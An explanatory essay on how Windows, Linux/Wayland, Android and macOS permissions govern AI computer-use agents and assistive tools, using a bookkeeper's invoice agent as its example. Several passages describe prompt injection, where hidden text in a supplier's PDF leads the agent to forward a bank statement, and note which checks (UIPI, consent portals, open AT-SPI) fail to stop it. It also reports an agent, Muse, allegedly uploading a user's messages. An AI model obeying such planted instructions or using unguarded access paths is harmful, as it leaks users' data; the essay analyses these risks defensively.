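Malware can still draw an imitation of the secure desktop on the ordinary one. Clicking Yes on the imitation gives the malware no administrator rights, because the prompt didn't come from Windows. But if the imitation asks for a password, the malware can collect whatever the person types. As a trusted path, the secure desktop is therefore better at keeping other software from operating the prompt than at preventing a convincing copy.

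A screen reader on the ordinary desktop can't read the prompt, even with UIAccess. According to Microsoft's current guidance, only a program started on the secure desktop, under the system's own account, can read it. A blind person therefore needs a screen reader running there as well to answer the prompt.

The same barrier affects remote support. When a prompt appears on the secure desktop, Windows pauses the helper's session, even though the helper may be the only person who knows the administrator password. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes a setting that lets UIAccess programs, including Windows Remote Assistance, move a standard user's prompts to the ordinary desktop. Microsoft leaves the setting off by default because a malicious program on that desktop might intercept what the person enters.

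### Agents at the same level as the user's programs

These protections mostly guard the computer against the programs a person runs, and do much less to guard those programs against one another. According to Microsoft's design document, programs at the medium level face no restrictions on how they interact with other programs and data at that level. These programs include the accounting program, the mail program and the browser with the bank tab. Files normally count as medium too, because Windows treats anything without a label of its own as medium.

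An agent started in the ordinary way runs at the medium integrity level, as do all the programs in this example, so they are still peers in the sense Microsoft described in 2002. If hidden text in the supplier's PDF gets the agent to forward a bank statement, it can open the file, attach it to a message and press Send. UIPI doesn't block any of these steps, because none of them sends input to a program at a higher level. No prompt appears on the secure desktop either, because sending email doesn't require administrator rights.

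Changing the levels doesn't help much. If the company ran its mail program and browser at the high level, a medium-level agent could no longer click in them. But both programs handle content from strangers, and an attacker who took control of either would have administrator rights. Running the accounting program at the high level would block the agent from the form it is supposed to fill in.

Lowering the agent's level would keep it from entering the invoice in that form too, and it could still leak the bank statement. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that Internet Explorer in Protected Mode, which runs at low integrity, can still read the user's files and connect to network services under the user's identity. Microsoft designed the mechanism mainly to stop less trusted programs from changing things, and it doesn't control where information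 goes. Internet Explorer needed a second process at medium integrity for tasks such as saving files.

Raising the agent's integrity level removes the limited protection that UIPI provides. If a user runs the agent as administrator because it keeps failing in an installer, the agent will be at the same level as every elevated program on the desktop, and UIPI will let it operate them all.

Integrity levels rank programs by trust, so they don't distinguish between programs at the same level. In the invoice task, the agent should be able to use the accounting form but not the bank tab, and both are at the medium level. Something therefore has to check each program the agent tries to use, or the agent has to work under another account or on another desktop where the bank tab isn't open.

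## Linux: what happened to screen readers and automation when Wayland replaced X11

On Windows, an ordinary agent and the accounting program can each operate the other. Linux desktops were even more open for decades because they relied on X11, a system for displaying windows and delivering input that let every program watch and operate all the others. Most have since moved to Wayland, which isolates programs from each other even when the same person started them. The move stopped agents from clicking directly in other programs' windows. It also disabled parts of the screen reader that blind Linux users depend on, and some of those parts didn't work for years.

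### Two ways of delivering input

Under X11, a program called the X server receives each keystroke and click and passes it to every program that has registered for that kind of event in that window. Programs can register for windows that aren't their own, so if the bookkeeper types her bank password into a browser, another program on the desktop can record it. Programs can also inject input through an X11 extension named XTEST and copy the picture in any visible window. Cua's *Linux and Wayland*, a technical page from the developers of CUA Driver, explains that X11 dates from a time when programs normally read and drove one another's windows.

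In Wayland, the X server's job goes to the compositor, the program that combines all the windows into the picture on the screen. According to Wayland's own design guide, the compositor tracks the position of every window, so when the user clicks, it can find the window under the pointer, convert the click's position into coordinates within that window, and send the click to that program alone. Keystrokes go only to the program that has focus. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Passive and active attacks via X11. Is Wayland any better?* saw no way for one program to eavesdrop on another's input under this model. Wayland also gives programs no screen-wide coordinates, and at first it had no way for one program to send input to another.

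Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, adopted Wayland gradually. Fedora adopted it first, in 2016. Ubuntu followed in 2017 but went back to X11 in its next release because screen sharing and remote desktop didn't work yet. These dates come from *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure*, by the maintainer of xdotool, a tool from 2007 that lets scripts type, click and move windows under X11.

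### What Orca lost

Orca is the screen reader of GNOME, one of the two main Linux desktops alongside KDE. In *Keyboard issues w/Orca screen reader*, dated 24 February, Gorse (2021) asked Wayland's developers for help with Orca's keyboard commands. Orca had always relied on programs to pass on their keystrokes. When the user pressed a key, the program's toolkit reported it to AT-SPI, the Linux accessibility interface, which forwarded it to Orca. Orca replied either that it had used the key or that the program could have it. This let Orca speak the name of each key, take commands such as "read the current line", and stop speaking when the user pressed Control.

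GTK 4, a new version of the GTK toolkit, dropped support for this relay. Under X11, Orca could easily watch the keys itself instead. Under Wayland, by design, Gorse's code received nothing when a keystroke went to another program. A blind person using a GTK 4 program in a Wayland session therefore couldn't give Orca commands there, or even press Control to stop it talking.

*Need API for screen reader to monitor/grab keys*, a request to the developers of GNOME's compositor, proposed one function for monitoring keys and another for intercepting them. It also warned against giving every program access to either.

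Four years later, in March 2025, GNOME 48 fixed support for Orca's shortcuts. GTK's *An accessibility update* (2025) credits Lukáš Tyrychtr and Carlos Garnacho with finishing the work.

Users also lost mouse review, in which Orca speaks whatever is under the pointer, according to *issues with wayland*, a list that accessibility developers kept. Mouse review failed because programs no longer reported the pointer's movements. Programs also reported their windows' position as 0,0, the top left corner of the screen, wherever the windows really were. Orca's clicks and one magnifier's positioning depended on the true positions. Braille displays and password managers that type the password for the user could no longer send keystrokes to programs.

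The missing positions affect agents too. According to Cua, GTK 4 programs report every control at 0,0 in screen coordinates, so an agent that relied on the accessibility tree for positions would click the same corner whether it was aiming for the Amount field or Submit.

### libei and the consent portal

In 2020, Peter Hutterer, a developer of Linux's input software, proposed replacing XTEST with a library called libei, for "emulated input". His status update *libei* (2021) describes how a program uses it. The program connects to the compositor, gives its name, and requests the devices it wants to imitate, such as a pointer, a keyboard and a touchscreen. The compositor can supply all, some or none of them. The program then signals that it is starting, sends its clicks, and signals that it has stopped.

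In Hutterer's prototype for GNOME, an icon changed while a program was sending input, and the user could see the connected programs by name and disconnect any of them. XTEST offered no such control. This would give a person a way to override an agent, and input that arrives through its own emulated device could also help identify which program sent it. Hutterer announced the first stable release of libei on 7 June 2023 (*libei 1.0.0*, 2023).

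libei carries the input but doesn't ask anyone's permission. That is the job of the RemoteDesktop portal. A portal is a desktop service through which a program requests something it can't do by itself, usually with a dialog for the user. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*, the specification, sets out the steps, which for the invoice agent would go like this:

1. The agent's program opens a session and lists the types of device it wants to control. It can request a view of the screen in the same session.
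2. The desktop shows the bookkeeper a dialog in which she chooses what to share.
3. If she agrees, the program gets a connection to the compositor and sends its clicks and keystrokes through libei.

The permission request lists keyboards and pointers but doesn't name the programs the agent can control with them. Once the bookkeeper agrees, the agent's keystrokes go to whichever window has focus, which could be a browser tab with her bank account open.

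Hutterer, in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals*, dates the connection between libei and the portal to portal version 1.17, in mid-2023. Xwayland, which runs X11 programs inside a Wayland session, has turned their XTEST requests into portal requests since version 23.2.0, so even a twenty-year-old program can trigger a consent dialog without being changed. Distributions were slow to enable this. Astone (2025), in *Enable input emulation through XDG Desktop Portal*, did so for Debian's development version only in November 2025.

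Hutterer has kept extending libei. At first it could send only key codes, as a physical keyboard does, so the keyboard layout determined which characters appeared. An agent entering "1,240.00" had to press Shift for the digits if the layout was French. Version 1.6 added a way to send the text itself in May 2026, for compositors that choose to support it. *libei and keysym/text events*, by Hutterer, describes the method.

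### Remembered consent

Version 2 of the portal lets a program request permission that lasts as long as it is running, or until the user revokes it, so that users don't have to approve the same agent repeatedly. If the user agrees, the program receives a single-use token for restoring the session, and each restored session comes with a new token. The dialog appears again if the user has revoked the permission or if a shared monitor is no longer there. Developers added remembered sessions in July 2023, according to the change log in Debian's copy of the code.

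Desktops took longer to remember permissions correctly. In *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, Sariputra (January 2024) reported that KDE forgot the remote desktop permission whenever the computer restarted, although GNOME 45.2 kept it. KDE fixed this in version 6.1.1. In *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, Szczygieł (2026) found that KDE later had the opposite fault and gave programs a token even when the user had left the "restore" box unchecked. KDE fixed that in 6.6.6.

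KDE's older code let any program outside a sandbox have access without showing the consent dialog. KDE's *RemoteDesktop*, the change that introduced remembered consent, ended this exemption.

### Local programs and "remote" control

The portal's name reflects its first purpose, which was to let someone operate a desktop from another computer. xdotool's maintainer wrote a test program that used the portal on the same machine, and reports that the permission prompts still described remote access. On GNOME 48, a request to "Allow remote interaction" appeared every few minutes with almost no explanation. KDE's prompt said that something called "transient" wanted to control input devices remotely.

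The maintainer also found no way to make the permission permanent on GNOME, which seems to conflict with Sariputra's result. The two programs may have made different requests, since the portal saves a permission only if a program requests it. Wording like this is also poorly suited to agents. A bookkeeper who has just started an agent on her own computer could reasonably refuse "remote" control. If she learns to accept it, she won't be alerted when malware triggers the same request.

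Besides consent dialogs, Wayland desktops differ in how programs send input and control windows. wlroots, a library that smaller compositors such as Sway use, has its own methods for virtual keyboards and pointers, and the libei project's *Tracking issue for portal support* lists wlroots support for libei as "Not planned". To move another program's window, a developer needs an extension on GNOME, a script on KDE, and a third method elsewhere. By contrast, xdotool's maintainer says, one program works on almost every X11 desktop. In *Wayland client and synthetic input*, Ådahl (2025) recommended the portal with libei to a developer who wanted to click from the keyboard, but added that it depends on the compositor.

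Linux also has uinput, which creates a virtual keyboard below the compositor. It requires administrator rights, so a developer who uses it to avoid a consent dialog gives the tool far more power than typing requires.

### Interfaces for assistive technology only

As on Windows, the user may need a screen reader to answer a consent dialog, so the screen reader can't depend on that dialog. *Using libei to support accessibility functionality on Wayland*, a discussion on libei's development site, concludes that a screen reader has to work without a prompt each time.

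GNOME gave Orca two dedicated interfaces. KeyboardMonitor lets it register its shortcuts, and PointerLocator gives it the position of the mouse, which restores mouse review. In the GNOME forum thread *My Accessibility Stack and the future on Wayland*, a developer calls these interfaces an informal specification shared between desktops and would like to extend them to other assistive tools. The developer argues that such tools need "hyper-privileged access to the desktop session", and that X11 never properly supported them. They worked there, the developer says, only because X11 had no security to stop them.

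Developers had considered giving Orca the same shortcuts portal as other programs. GNOME's *Consider the Global Shortcuts Portal* explains that Orca would then have to send a new list of shortcuts every time the user moved into or out of a text field. On a web page, "h" takes an Orca user to the next heading, but in a text field it has to type an h. With the old relay, Orca could check at each keystroke which of these applied.

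The most detailed plan for a portal reserved for assistive technology is the *Accessibility Shortcuts Portal Proposal*. Ådahl, who summarised it, opposed a yes-or-no dialog because people who see many of them stop reading them and just agree. Instead, a program would declare itself an assistive technology, and the user would have to turn it on in the accessibility settings, much as on Android. A distribution could approve its own screen reader in advance, so a blind person could use the computer from the first boot.

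The participants had no solution for programs that falsely declare themselves assistive. One suggestion was to forbid such programs from taking over letters, Enter or Backspace, but a developer replied that screen readers use all of these as commands. That developer later gave up the work, and the GNOME Foundation said it planned to take over after finishing the general shortcuts portal. A separate draft, the *Accessibility Input Protocol*, would extend Wayland itself to let assistive technology tell the compositor whether to drop or deliver each keystroke.

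Some developers and users prefer a more general solution. In the KDE forum's thread *My Accessibility Stack and the future on Wayland*, one participant would let any program inject input, but only with the user's explicit consent, because injecting input amounts to impersonating the user. A KDE developer in the thread wants to go further and standardise input injection and screen recording for all programs outside a sandbox, but expects GNOME to refuse. In Fedora's *Are unified Accessibility permissions for Wayland possible?*, a user asked in 2023 for a single switch like the one on a Mac, which covers window managers and text expanders as well as voice control.

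These positions are partly compatible. The GNOME developer plans a privileged interface behind a permission prompt, and Orca could keep its special access while other programs used the RemoteDesktop portal. Tools such as xdotool are harder to classify. Its maintainer describes people who run one script because they no longer have the dexterity for the twenty manual steps it replaces. They use xdotool as assistive technology, but it wasn't designed as such, so an interface for recognised assistive tools might exclude it.

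### The accessibility tree stayed open

Wayland restricted injected input but not AT-SPI, which runs separately. Catanzaro (2015), in *xdg-app and a11y*, called the connection to AT-SPI "a total sandbox escape" because a program could use it to inspect other programs and send them keyboard input. Blocking the connection would have made sandboxed programs inaccessible. In the later discussion of the accessibility portal, a developer confirmed that any program could still read and operate others through AT-SPI without permission. According to Ådahl's summary, that includes reading everything the user types.

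In a Wayland session, an ordinary agent can use the accessibility tree to read the Amount field, write 1,240.00 into it and press Submit without any consent dialog. It needs the bookkeeper's permission to submit the same invoice with a simulated mouse click.

Newton, a project to replace AT-SPI, would have closed much of this gap. Its developer, Matt Campbell, is visually impaired and previously worked on accessibility at Microsoft. Under Newton, programs send their accessibility trees to the compositor, which forwards them to the assistive technology over a channel that sandboxed programs can't access. The compositor could also verify that an event comes from the program that has focus, which Orca can't do at present (Brockmeier, 2024, *Modernizing accessibility for desktop Linux*).

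GNOME's *Update on Newton, the Wayland-native accessibility project* reported in June 2024 that Orca was basically usable with several GTK 4 programs, even inside a sandbox. Newton still couldn't inject mouse clicks or provide screen coordinates, so there was no solution for eye tracking, and Campbell's contract was about to end. A year later, the GTK project described the new protocol as incomplete and unmerged, although Tyrychtr and Garnacho had taken their fix for Orca's shortcuts from it.

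### What agents use in late 2026

Agent developers were late to support Wayland. In May 2026, Cua still advised people to log in to an X11 session if CUA Driver couldn't see their programs. On 18 June, Bonacci's *Inside Linux computer-use* (2026) described the driver's Wayland support as a preview. Cua added input through the portal, libei and wlroots the following week (*Changelog*, 2026).

By November, Cua's *Platform support* listed X11 as supported and the main Wayland desktops as supported with limits or experimental. Cua counts a feature as supported only if a test confirms its effect in the program or on the desktop.

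| Desktop | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| X11 | Supported | Some toolkits reject input to background windows |
| Sway | Supported with limits | No injected input to background windows |
| GNOME | Supported with limits | Needs a helper inside the desktop shell |
| KDE | Experimental | Cannot direct injected input to a chosen window |
| Hyprland | Experimental | Isolated input needs an optional plugin |

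On Linux, CUA Driver uses the accessibility tree by default because it is the one method that behaves the same on X11 and Wayland. The driver also uses the tree for some coordinate clicks. If the model requests a click at (640, 655), the driver finds the control at that point and performs the control's action. A GTK 4 button contains a label of nearly the same size, and activating the label does nothing, so the driver has to select the button itself. A supervisor reading the model's requests will see a click in these cases, even though the program received a press action through the accessibility interface.

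The driver locates a control by adding its position within the window to the window's position on the screen. On GNOME, only the compositor has the window's position, so Cua supplies a helper that runs inside GNOME's shell and reports it. The driver can write text directly into an accessible field, but it needs either the portal or Xwayland for programs that require real key presses.

Other developers combine the same parts differently. *@agent-sh/computer-use-linux* (avifenesh, 2026), an agent package published in November, uses accessibility trees, screenshots and injected input, and shows an on-screen indicator while the agent is active. *I Built a Wayland-Native AI Computer Use Server Because Nobody Else Did* describes portal-use, a server that relies on the portal and libei so that the user approves the session and can revoke it. An agent with its own desktop can also keep using X11,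 because X11's openness does little harm when no one else's programs are there.

### The cost of restricting first

Wayland's developers knew early that some programs would need exceptions. In 2014, LWN, a Linux news site, described a debate over whether to grant privileges to particular programs in advance or ask the user when a program needed them. Peres, a participant, wanted both, along with a way for users to see and withdraw the privileges. Fedora shipped Wayland in 2016 without a general way to inject input. libei, a library for this purpose, reached version 1.0.0 in 2023.

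Wayland is better than X11 for some purposes. It can show people which program is clicking and let them refuse it, which X11 never could. An ordinary program under Wayland also can't collect keystrokes just by registering for them. But as long as AT-SPI remains open, much of that protection holds only for sandboxed programs, and an unsandboxed program can still read the bookkeeper's mail.

The long gap also pushed developers towards riskier workarounds. A tool that uses uinput runs with administrator rights, and a GNOME extension runs inside the desktop shell, the most trusted program in the session. Cua's helper runs there only to get window positions, so a narrow interface that provided them from the start would have made it unnecessary.

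Designing the replacements before the switch to Wayland might not have produced them sooner. GNOME's developers say they lack people to do the work, and a German public fund, the Sovereign Tech Fund, paid for Newton. But because the switch came first, the delay fell on disabled people. They could go back to X11 while it remained an option at login, but GNOME has since removed that option.

Talon Voice lets people control a computer by voice, eye movement and noises. In 2026, OSnews' *accessibility input tool removes x11 support* relayed a report that Talon's only developer would soon drop Linux from the public release because users kept asking for Wayland support, which he said he couldn't provide. KDE developers told OSnews that Wayland already had every interface Talon needed and that he had ignored their offers of help. One of them looked through the scripts that Talon users share and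 found that about 95% of the keyboard and text calls simply sent a key, which libei can do. xdotool's maintainer sided with Talon's developer because supporting "Wayland" means supporting at least three different platforms. The Talon user who started both forum threads wrote part of the discussion using eye tracking and can no longer use GNOME.

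## Android and macOS: reserving the accessibility permission for assistive tools

Linux developers have discussed a portal that would admit only assistive technology, but they haven't finished one. Google and Apple both built versions of the idea in 2026. Google changed the Android 17 beta so that, in a high-security mode, only accessibility tools can use the accessibility interface. Apple gave assistive technology its own permission in macOS 27.3. Other programs that control the Mac now need a different permission, which carries much sterner warnings and which the user can limit to particular programs.

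### What an Android accessibility service can do

Android normally stops an app from reading or operating other apps, but its accessibility interface, AccessibilityService, is an exception. Once the user turns on an app's accessibility service, the app can view the screen, observe the user's actions and perform gestures, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*. A screen reader needs this access to read a banking app's contents aloud and press its buttons on command.

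Other apps use the same powers. Password managers such as Bitwarden use them to find the login fields in other apps, as heise's *Android 17* notes. The app dynamicSpot reads notifications and shows them in a floating pop-up that imitates the iPhone's Dynamic Island.

Android malware also often uses AccessibilityService to spy on login details in other apps and send them to its operators, according to heise, which gives the banking trojan Anatsa as an example. A banking trojan is malware that steals from people's bank accounts, usually after posing as a harmless app.

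AccessibilityService is an obvious choice for an agent that has to work in other companies' apps, although Android 17 also has a separate framework for agent automation.

### Google's restrictions

In 2017 Google threatened to remove apps that misused the accessibility interface from its Play Store. heise sees no sign that Google ever carried out the threat, and calls its efforts before 2026 half-hearted. Android 16 added an optional flag for developers to protect sensitive data in their own apps, but the flag helps only if the banking app's developer has used it.

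Google also began to separate accessibility tools from other apps that use the interface. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) explains how this works. If an app is designed to help disabled people, its developer adds an attribute named isAccessibilityTool to a file that describes the service. Screen readers and Braille systems qualify, as do switch and voice input for people with motor impairments. Tools for people with other disabilities, including cognitive ones, can qualify as well. The apps that fall outside the definition can include:

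- automation tools and assistants
- monitoring apps
- antivirus apps and system cleaners
- launchers, which replace the phone's home screen

Users could turn on any service they liked regardless of this classification until Google connected the classification to Advanced Protection Mode, which was introduced with Android 16 for people at high risk of attack. A single switch turns on Android's strongest security features, including a log of intrusions and protection against attacks through the USB port.

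In February 2026, Android Authority found a new restriction in Canary, an early test version of Android. With the mode on, users couldn't give accessibility access to an app that didn't meet the definition, and Android withdrew any access such apps already had. By March the restriction was active in Android 17 Beta 2. Android Authority tried dynamicSpot on a phone running the beta and could use it only after switching off the whole mode. On a second phone running stable Android 16, dynamicSpot still worked with the mode on.

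Android Authority had "no doubt" that the stable release of Android 17 would include the block, but it tested only the beta. Its tests therefore don't show whether Google kept the rule unchanged or added exceptions before release.

In its beta form, the rule applies only to people who have chosen the mode, and most victims of banking trojans presumably haven't. With the mode on, Android would refuse the accessibility permission to an agent that enters invoices in a phone's accounting app, because the agent would be both an assistant and an automation tool. Malware loses the permission, but so do antivirus apps. According to heise, a user who wants a blocked app can turn the mode off from the message that announces the block, but this also removes the mode's other protections.

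### One permission for everything on the Mac

The Mac had no such classification until November 2026. If a program tries to control the Mac through the accessibility interface, macOS alerts the user, who has to grant access in the Privacy & Security settings (Apple, *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*). The permission covers far more than most programs need.

The clipboard manager Maccy, for example, keeps a list of what the user has copied and pastes old entries into whatever program the user is working in. macOS has no function for pasting into another program, so Maccy simulates pressing Command-V. To do that, it needs the full Accessibility permission, the same one an agent uses to operate the accounting program. Maccy's developer, quoted in Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026), has spent eight years trying to explain this to non-technical users. Another developer,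 in the Apple forum thread *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, needed the permission only to send key presses and mouse movements.

By macOS 27.2, Apple had labelled the setting "Device Control and Data Access". According to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), Apple told users that a program with this access could send email, edit photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other program. The label was clearer, but the setting was still a single switch, so Maccy's users had to allow all of this to paste text.

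Mac users had probably agreed to many permission requests already. Snell (2024), in *Apple's permissions features are out of balance*, traces the build-up of these requests, for which Apple had once mocked Windows Vista, to macOS Catalina in 2019. Snell says Apple has added more since, sometimes requiring the same permission several times in different places.

### The October warning

The events of late 2026 began with a different permission, Full Disk Access, which lets a program read files that macOS otherwise protects, such as the user's mail and messages. On 2 October, Apple announced that it would add controls requiring "very explicit user action" to grant this access. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Apple said that the permission existed for backup programs, that some developers were using it in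 ways that exposed people's data without their full understanding, and that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable.

Apple didn't name any developer. According to Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, the likely cause was a complaint about Muse, Meta's agent. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, had written that Muse read and uploaded his messages without permission. Muse can do that only if the user has granted it Full Disk Access and turned on a connection to Messages. Aten said that he had declined the connection and later found it on. He was less clear about whether he had granted Full Disk Access, and the developer Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that he must have at some point. If Johnson is right, macOS enforced its permission correctly and the problem was a user's misunderstanding, which is also how Apple described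 it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, discusses the announcement alongside several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. These incidents are weaker grounds for Apple's change, because a permission on a user's Mac doesn't protect another organisation's systems.

Gruber explains why Mac users might misjudge the permission. On an iPhone, an app like Muse can't read a person's email or iMessages even if they agree to everything it requests, but on a Mac, agreeing to everything gives the app access to nearly the whole disk. Many of the roughly 150 million Mac users also have iPhones, and they may assume that Apple wouldn't let them allow anything truly dangerous. Gruber had no figures on how many had complained to Apple, and asked staff at its shops to get in touch.

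Developers had other complaints about Full Disk Access. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) writes that almost all of his Mac software uses the permission. His junk mail filter, SpamSieve, needs the user's mail but also has to request access to messages and browsing history, because the permission can't be limited to mail. SpamSieve also can't explain its request in a system dialog, as a program that wants the user's contacts can. Once a program has the permission, the user can't check how the program used it.

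### What macOS 27.3 changes

Apple published its changes on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3, and they went beyond Full Disk Access. "Device Control and Data Access" became two settings:

| | Accessibility | System & App Protection Override |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control | Other programs that control programs, such as agents |
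| How a program qualifies | Apple grants its developer an entitlement | The user adds it in the settings |
| What the user decides | Whether to allow it | Which programs it may control, or the whole Mac |

An entitlement is a right that Apple approves for a particular program. A new assistive tool with an entitlement keeps the simpler procedure from before 27.3. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, programs Apple already knows keep that procedure for now without an entitlement, and Apple has promised to give details later.

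The invoice agent would go under System & App Protection Override. The bookkeeper adds it in the settings and can then choose which programs it may control, in her case the PDF viewer and the accounting program. In the example Hackett passes on, a user allows Mail but not Messages. The bookkeeper can also make the agent ask every time it needs access.

If she prefers not to choose, she can override the protections altogether. A large dialog then lists what the agent will be able to do, including read, change and delete all her data, use websites as her, and monitor everything she does. She has to confirm each item with a red OK button. According to Apple's support document, quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026), such a program can also see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke.

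Tsai found the two settings confusing. The dialog seems to grant Full Disk Access too, but as far as Tsai could tell it doesn't. Lacking that access may not limit an agent much, since the agent can open Mail and read a message there even if it can't read Mail's files. The Accessibility setting still carries a warning that a program can "control apps as if they were you". A screen reader with the entitlement therefore appears to have much the same power over other programs as an agent with a full override, and Apple has mostly changed how programs get that power.

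Apple treated Full Disk Access similarly. The default button now lets users pick folders, and granting full access requires clicking several red confirmation buttons and entering a password. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, pointed out that programs still couldn't request particular folders or find out which ones the user had chosen. Apple advised unsure users to contact the developer. A later beta partly fixed this with Private Folders, which lets a program request specific sensitive folders, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*.

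macOS 27.3 reached its release candidate, normally the last test version, in the week of 8 December. Gruber (2026), in *MacOS 27.3’s Live Activity Indicator for ‘System & App Protection Override’*, describes it, along with a menu-bar indicator that shows when programs use the new permission.

Apple's new procedure does not affect permissions that people have already granted. Apple made the change because it believed people had given agents access without understanding it, yet someone who did that in September will see no new dialog, and the agent will keep its access. Google, by contrast, withdrew existing access in Advanced Protection Mode. Apple's choice spares millions of people from setting up their utilities again, and presumably spares some disabled people from losing a tool overnight. But the people Apple worried about most will see the warnings only when they install another agent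 or buy another Mac.

### The dispute over the warnings

Wojciech Kulik, a developer quoted by Tsai, counted nine clicks to grant the new permission. Before macOS 27.3, a user could drag the program into a list. Kulik calls parts of the dialog's text misleading and other parts false, and objects that it frightens users without clearly explaining what the permission is for.

Kulik also says that developers can't narrow the permission. Maccy's developer, for example, can't declare that Maccy will only ever send Command-V. Apple lets users narrow the permission by choosing which programs it applies to, but that doesn't help much with Maccy, since people paste into nearly every program they have.

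Matt Ronge complains that the dialog "makes remote desktop apps look like malware". He accepts that Apple designed it for agents such as Muse and Dots, but says it also hurts many other developers. A remote-desktop program does need to see and control everything, so the dialog's description may well be accurate. It's alarming because it doesn't mention that the user wants this access in order to reach the Mac from somewhere else. Linux users had the reverse problem, with prompts that described a local program as "remote".

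Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, worries that if people have to click through Apple's most serious warning to install a small microphone utility, they will eventually take it less seriously when an agent triggers it. The utility, Unclack, mutes the microphone while its user types on a loud keyboard. To do that, it has to monitor the keyboard constantly, as a program that steals passwords would. Heer expects Apple to reply that macOS has no good way of telling the two apart automatically.

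Gruber defends the dialogs, arguing that permissions this powerful "deserve an exceptional interface" and that the old alerts looked too ordinary for what they allowed. He considers it unavoidable that experienced users and the developers who serve them will be inconvenienced by protection that mostly benefits other people. But he objects to the indicator, which was always visible on his Mac because he runs several utilities that constantly use the permission.

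Gruber also says that the new procedure solves the problem of people not understanding what they allow, but Kulik's objection is stronger on this point. Completing nine clicks shows that a person was determined to finish. Someone following a set-up video would need about as many clicks as someone who had read every line, and nobody has yet published a comparison of what users understood before and after the change.

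Peter Steinberger, a developer also quoted by Tsai, complains that people wanted fewer permission alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without constant supervision, but Apple gave them "new scary alerts" instead. He can't leave an agent alone to build iPhone apps even on a Mac with nothing on it to protect. Granting a permission once is a small nuisance on a Mac that someone keeps for years, but a larger one for a developer who sets up fresh machines for agents, because a person may have to click through the dialog on each. Companies could previously grant the Accessibility permission centrally on the Macs they manage, but Apple removed that option in macOS 27.0, as an Apple engineer confirmed in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*.

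### Apple's own assistant

Muse needs a permission that comes with a page of warnings, but Siri doesn't. Viticci reports that Apple's Siri AI has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access, but doesn't go through the same procedure or appear in the list of programs with that permission. Heer adds that in macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence can use information from a user's programs unless the user excludes them. Other companies' agents have no access by default.

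Apple can argue for this on the grounds that people who buy a Mac already trust it with the operating system, which can read everything on the computer anyway, and have agreed to its licence and privacy policy. That addresses the worry that a company will misuse the data, but not the risk of prompt injection. If a false instruction in a supplier's PDF can mislead Muse, it might also mislead Siri, even though Apple makes both the computer and the assistant. Siri would therefore need the same limits, particularly if Apple makes it more of an agent, as Bloomberg has reported it is considering.

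Heer doesn't believe Apple acted to protect Siri. He still worries about the effect, because a company that controls the platform can use privacy and security arguments to hold back competitors. He thinks lawmakers should be setting these rules, and that people should be able to give a well-known company's software broad access without ending up with something indistinguishable from malware.

Viticci thinks the change could help Apple's competitors. Someone who doesn't trust Meta with a whole Mac might still install Muse if macOS confined it to one folder. This depends on whether Meta and OpenAI make their agents work with partial access, because if an agent required the full permission to start, users would go straight to the red buttons.

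### Who certifies the purpose

Google and Apple both decide whether to grant the accessibility permission based on a program's purpose. The operating system can't observe that purpose, so someone has to declare it and someone has to check the declaration.

On Android, developers use an attribute in the app's own files to declare that it is an assistive tool. The attribute doesn't prove this, because the developer of a trojan can add it as easily as the developer of a screen reader. Its value depends on how well Google checks the apps that use it, and heise's account of the years since 2017 isn't encouraging. Advanced Protection Mode also makes a false declaration more valuable, because when the mode is on, an app that isn't an assistive tool can now get the accessibility permission only by claiming to be one.

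Apple checks each program itself before granting the entitlement. This is stronger than the Windows rule for UIAccess, which requires a signature from a trusted publisher but no review of what the program does. It also gives Apple a lot of discretion. Apple will decide whether a voice-control program with a built-in language model counts as assistive technology, while selling an assistant that competes with it. Until Apple publishes the criteria, developers can't know in advance whether their programs will qualify. Established assistive tools are safe for now because Apple recognises them, but a volunteer who writes a new screen reader has to apply.

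Even an accurate certificate describes a program only as it was when reviewed. A screen reader might qualify this year and add an agent next year that fills in forms by itself. Its purpose would still be to help blind people, but it would now read instructions in a supplier's PDF and might follow them. For certification to address that risk, reviewers have to examine what the program does with its access and repeat the review when the program changes.

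### Disabled people who use agents

Suppose the bookkeeper has a severe tremor. She can use a mouse, but slowly and with many mistakes, so she tells an agent to copy the amount from the PDF into the form. Her colleague uses the same agent to save a few minutes. A declaration attached to the program can't record that the agent is assistive technology for her but a convenience for him.

Google's definition depends on what the developer designed the app to do. An agent built for people with motor impairments might qualify as voice input, or as a tool for people with several disabilities. A general-purpose agent would be classed with assistants, which do not qualify, even if it served the same people better. Disabled people would then be restricted to specialised products, which tend to have fewer developers. The Linux users who replace twenty painful steps with one xdotool script are in a similar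 position.

Android's rule gives her no way to request an exception. If she is also at high risk of attack, perhaps because she works for a newspaper that hackers want to target, she must give up either the agent or all of Advanced Protection Mode. Android Authority calls the loss of such apps a fair trade for people who need strong protection. That is reasonable for dynamicSpot, but someone who relies on an app to operate her phone could find herself unable to use her phone after turning on the mode.

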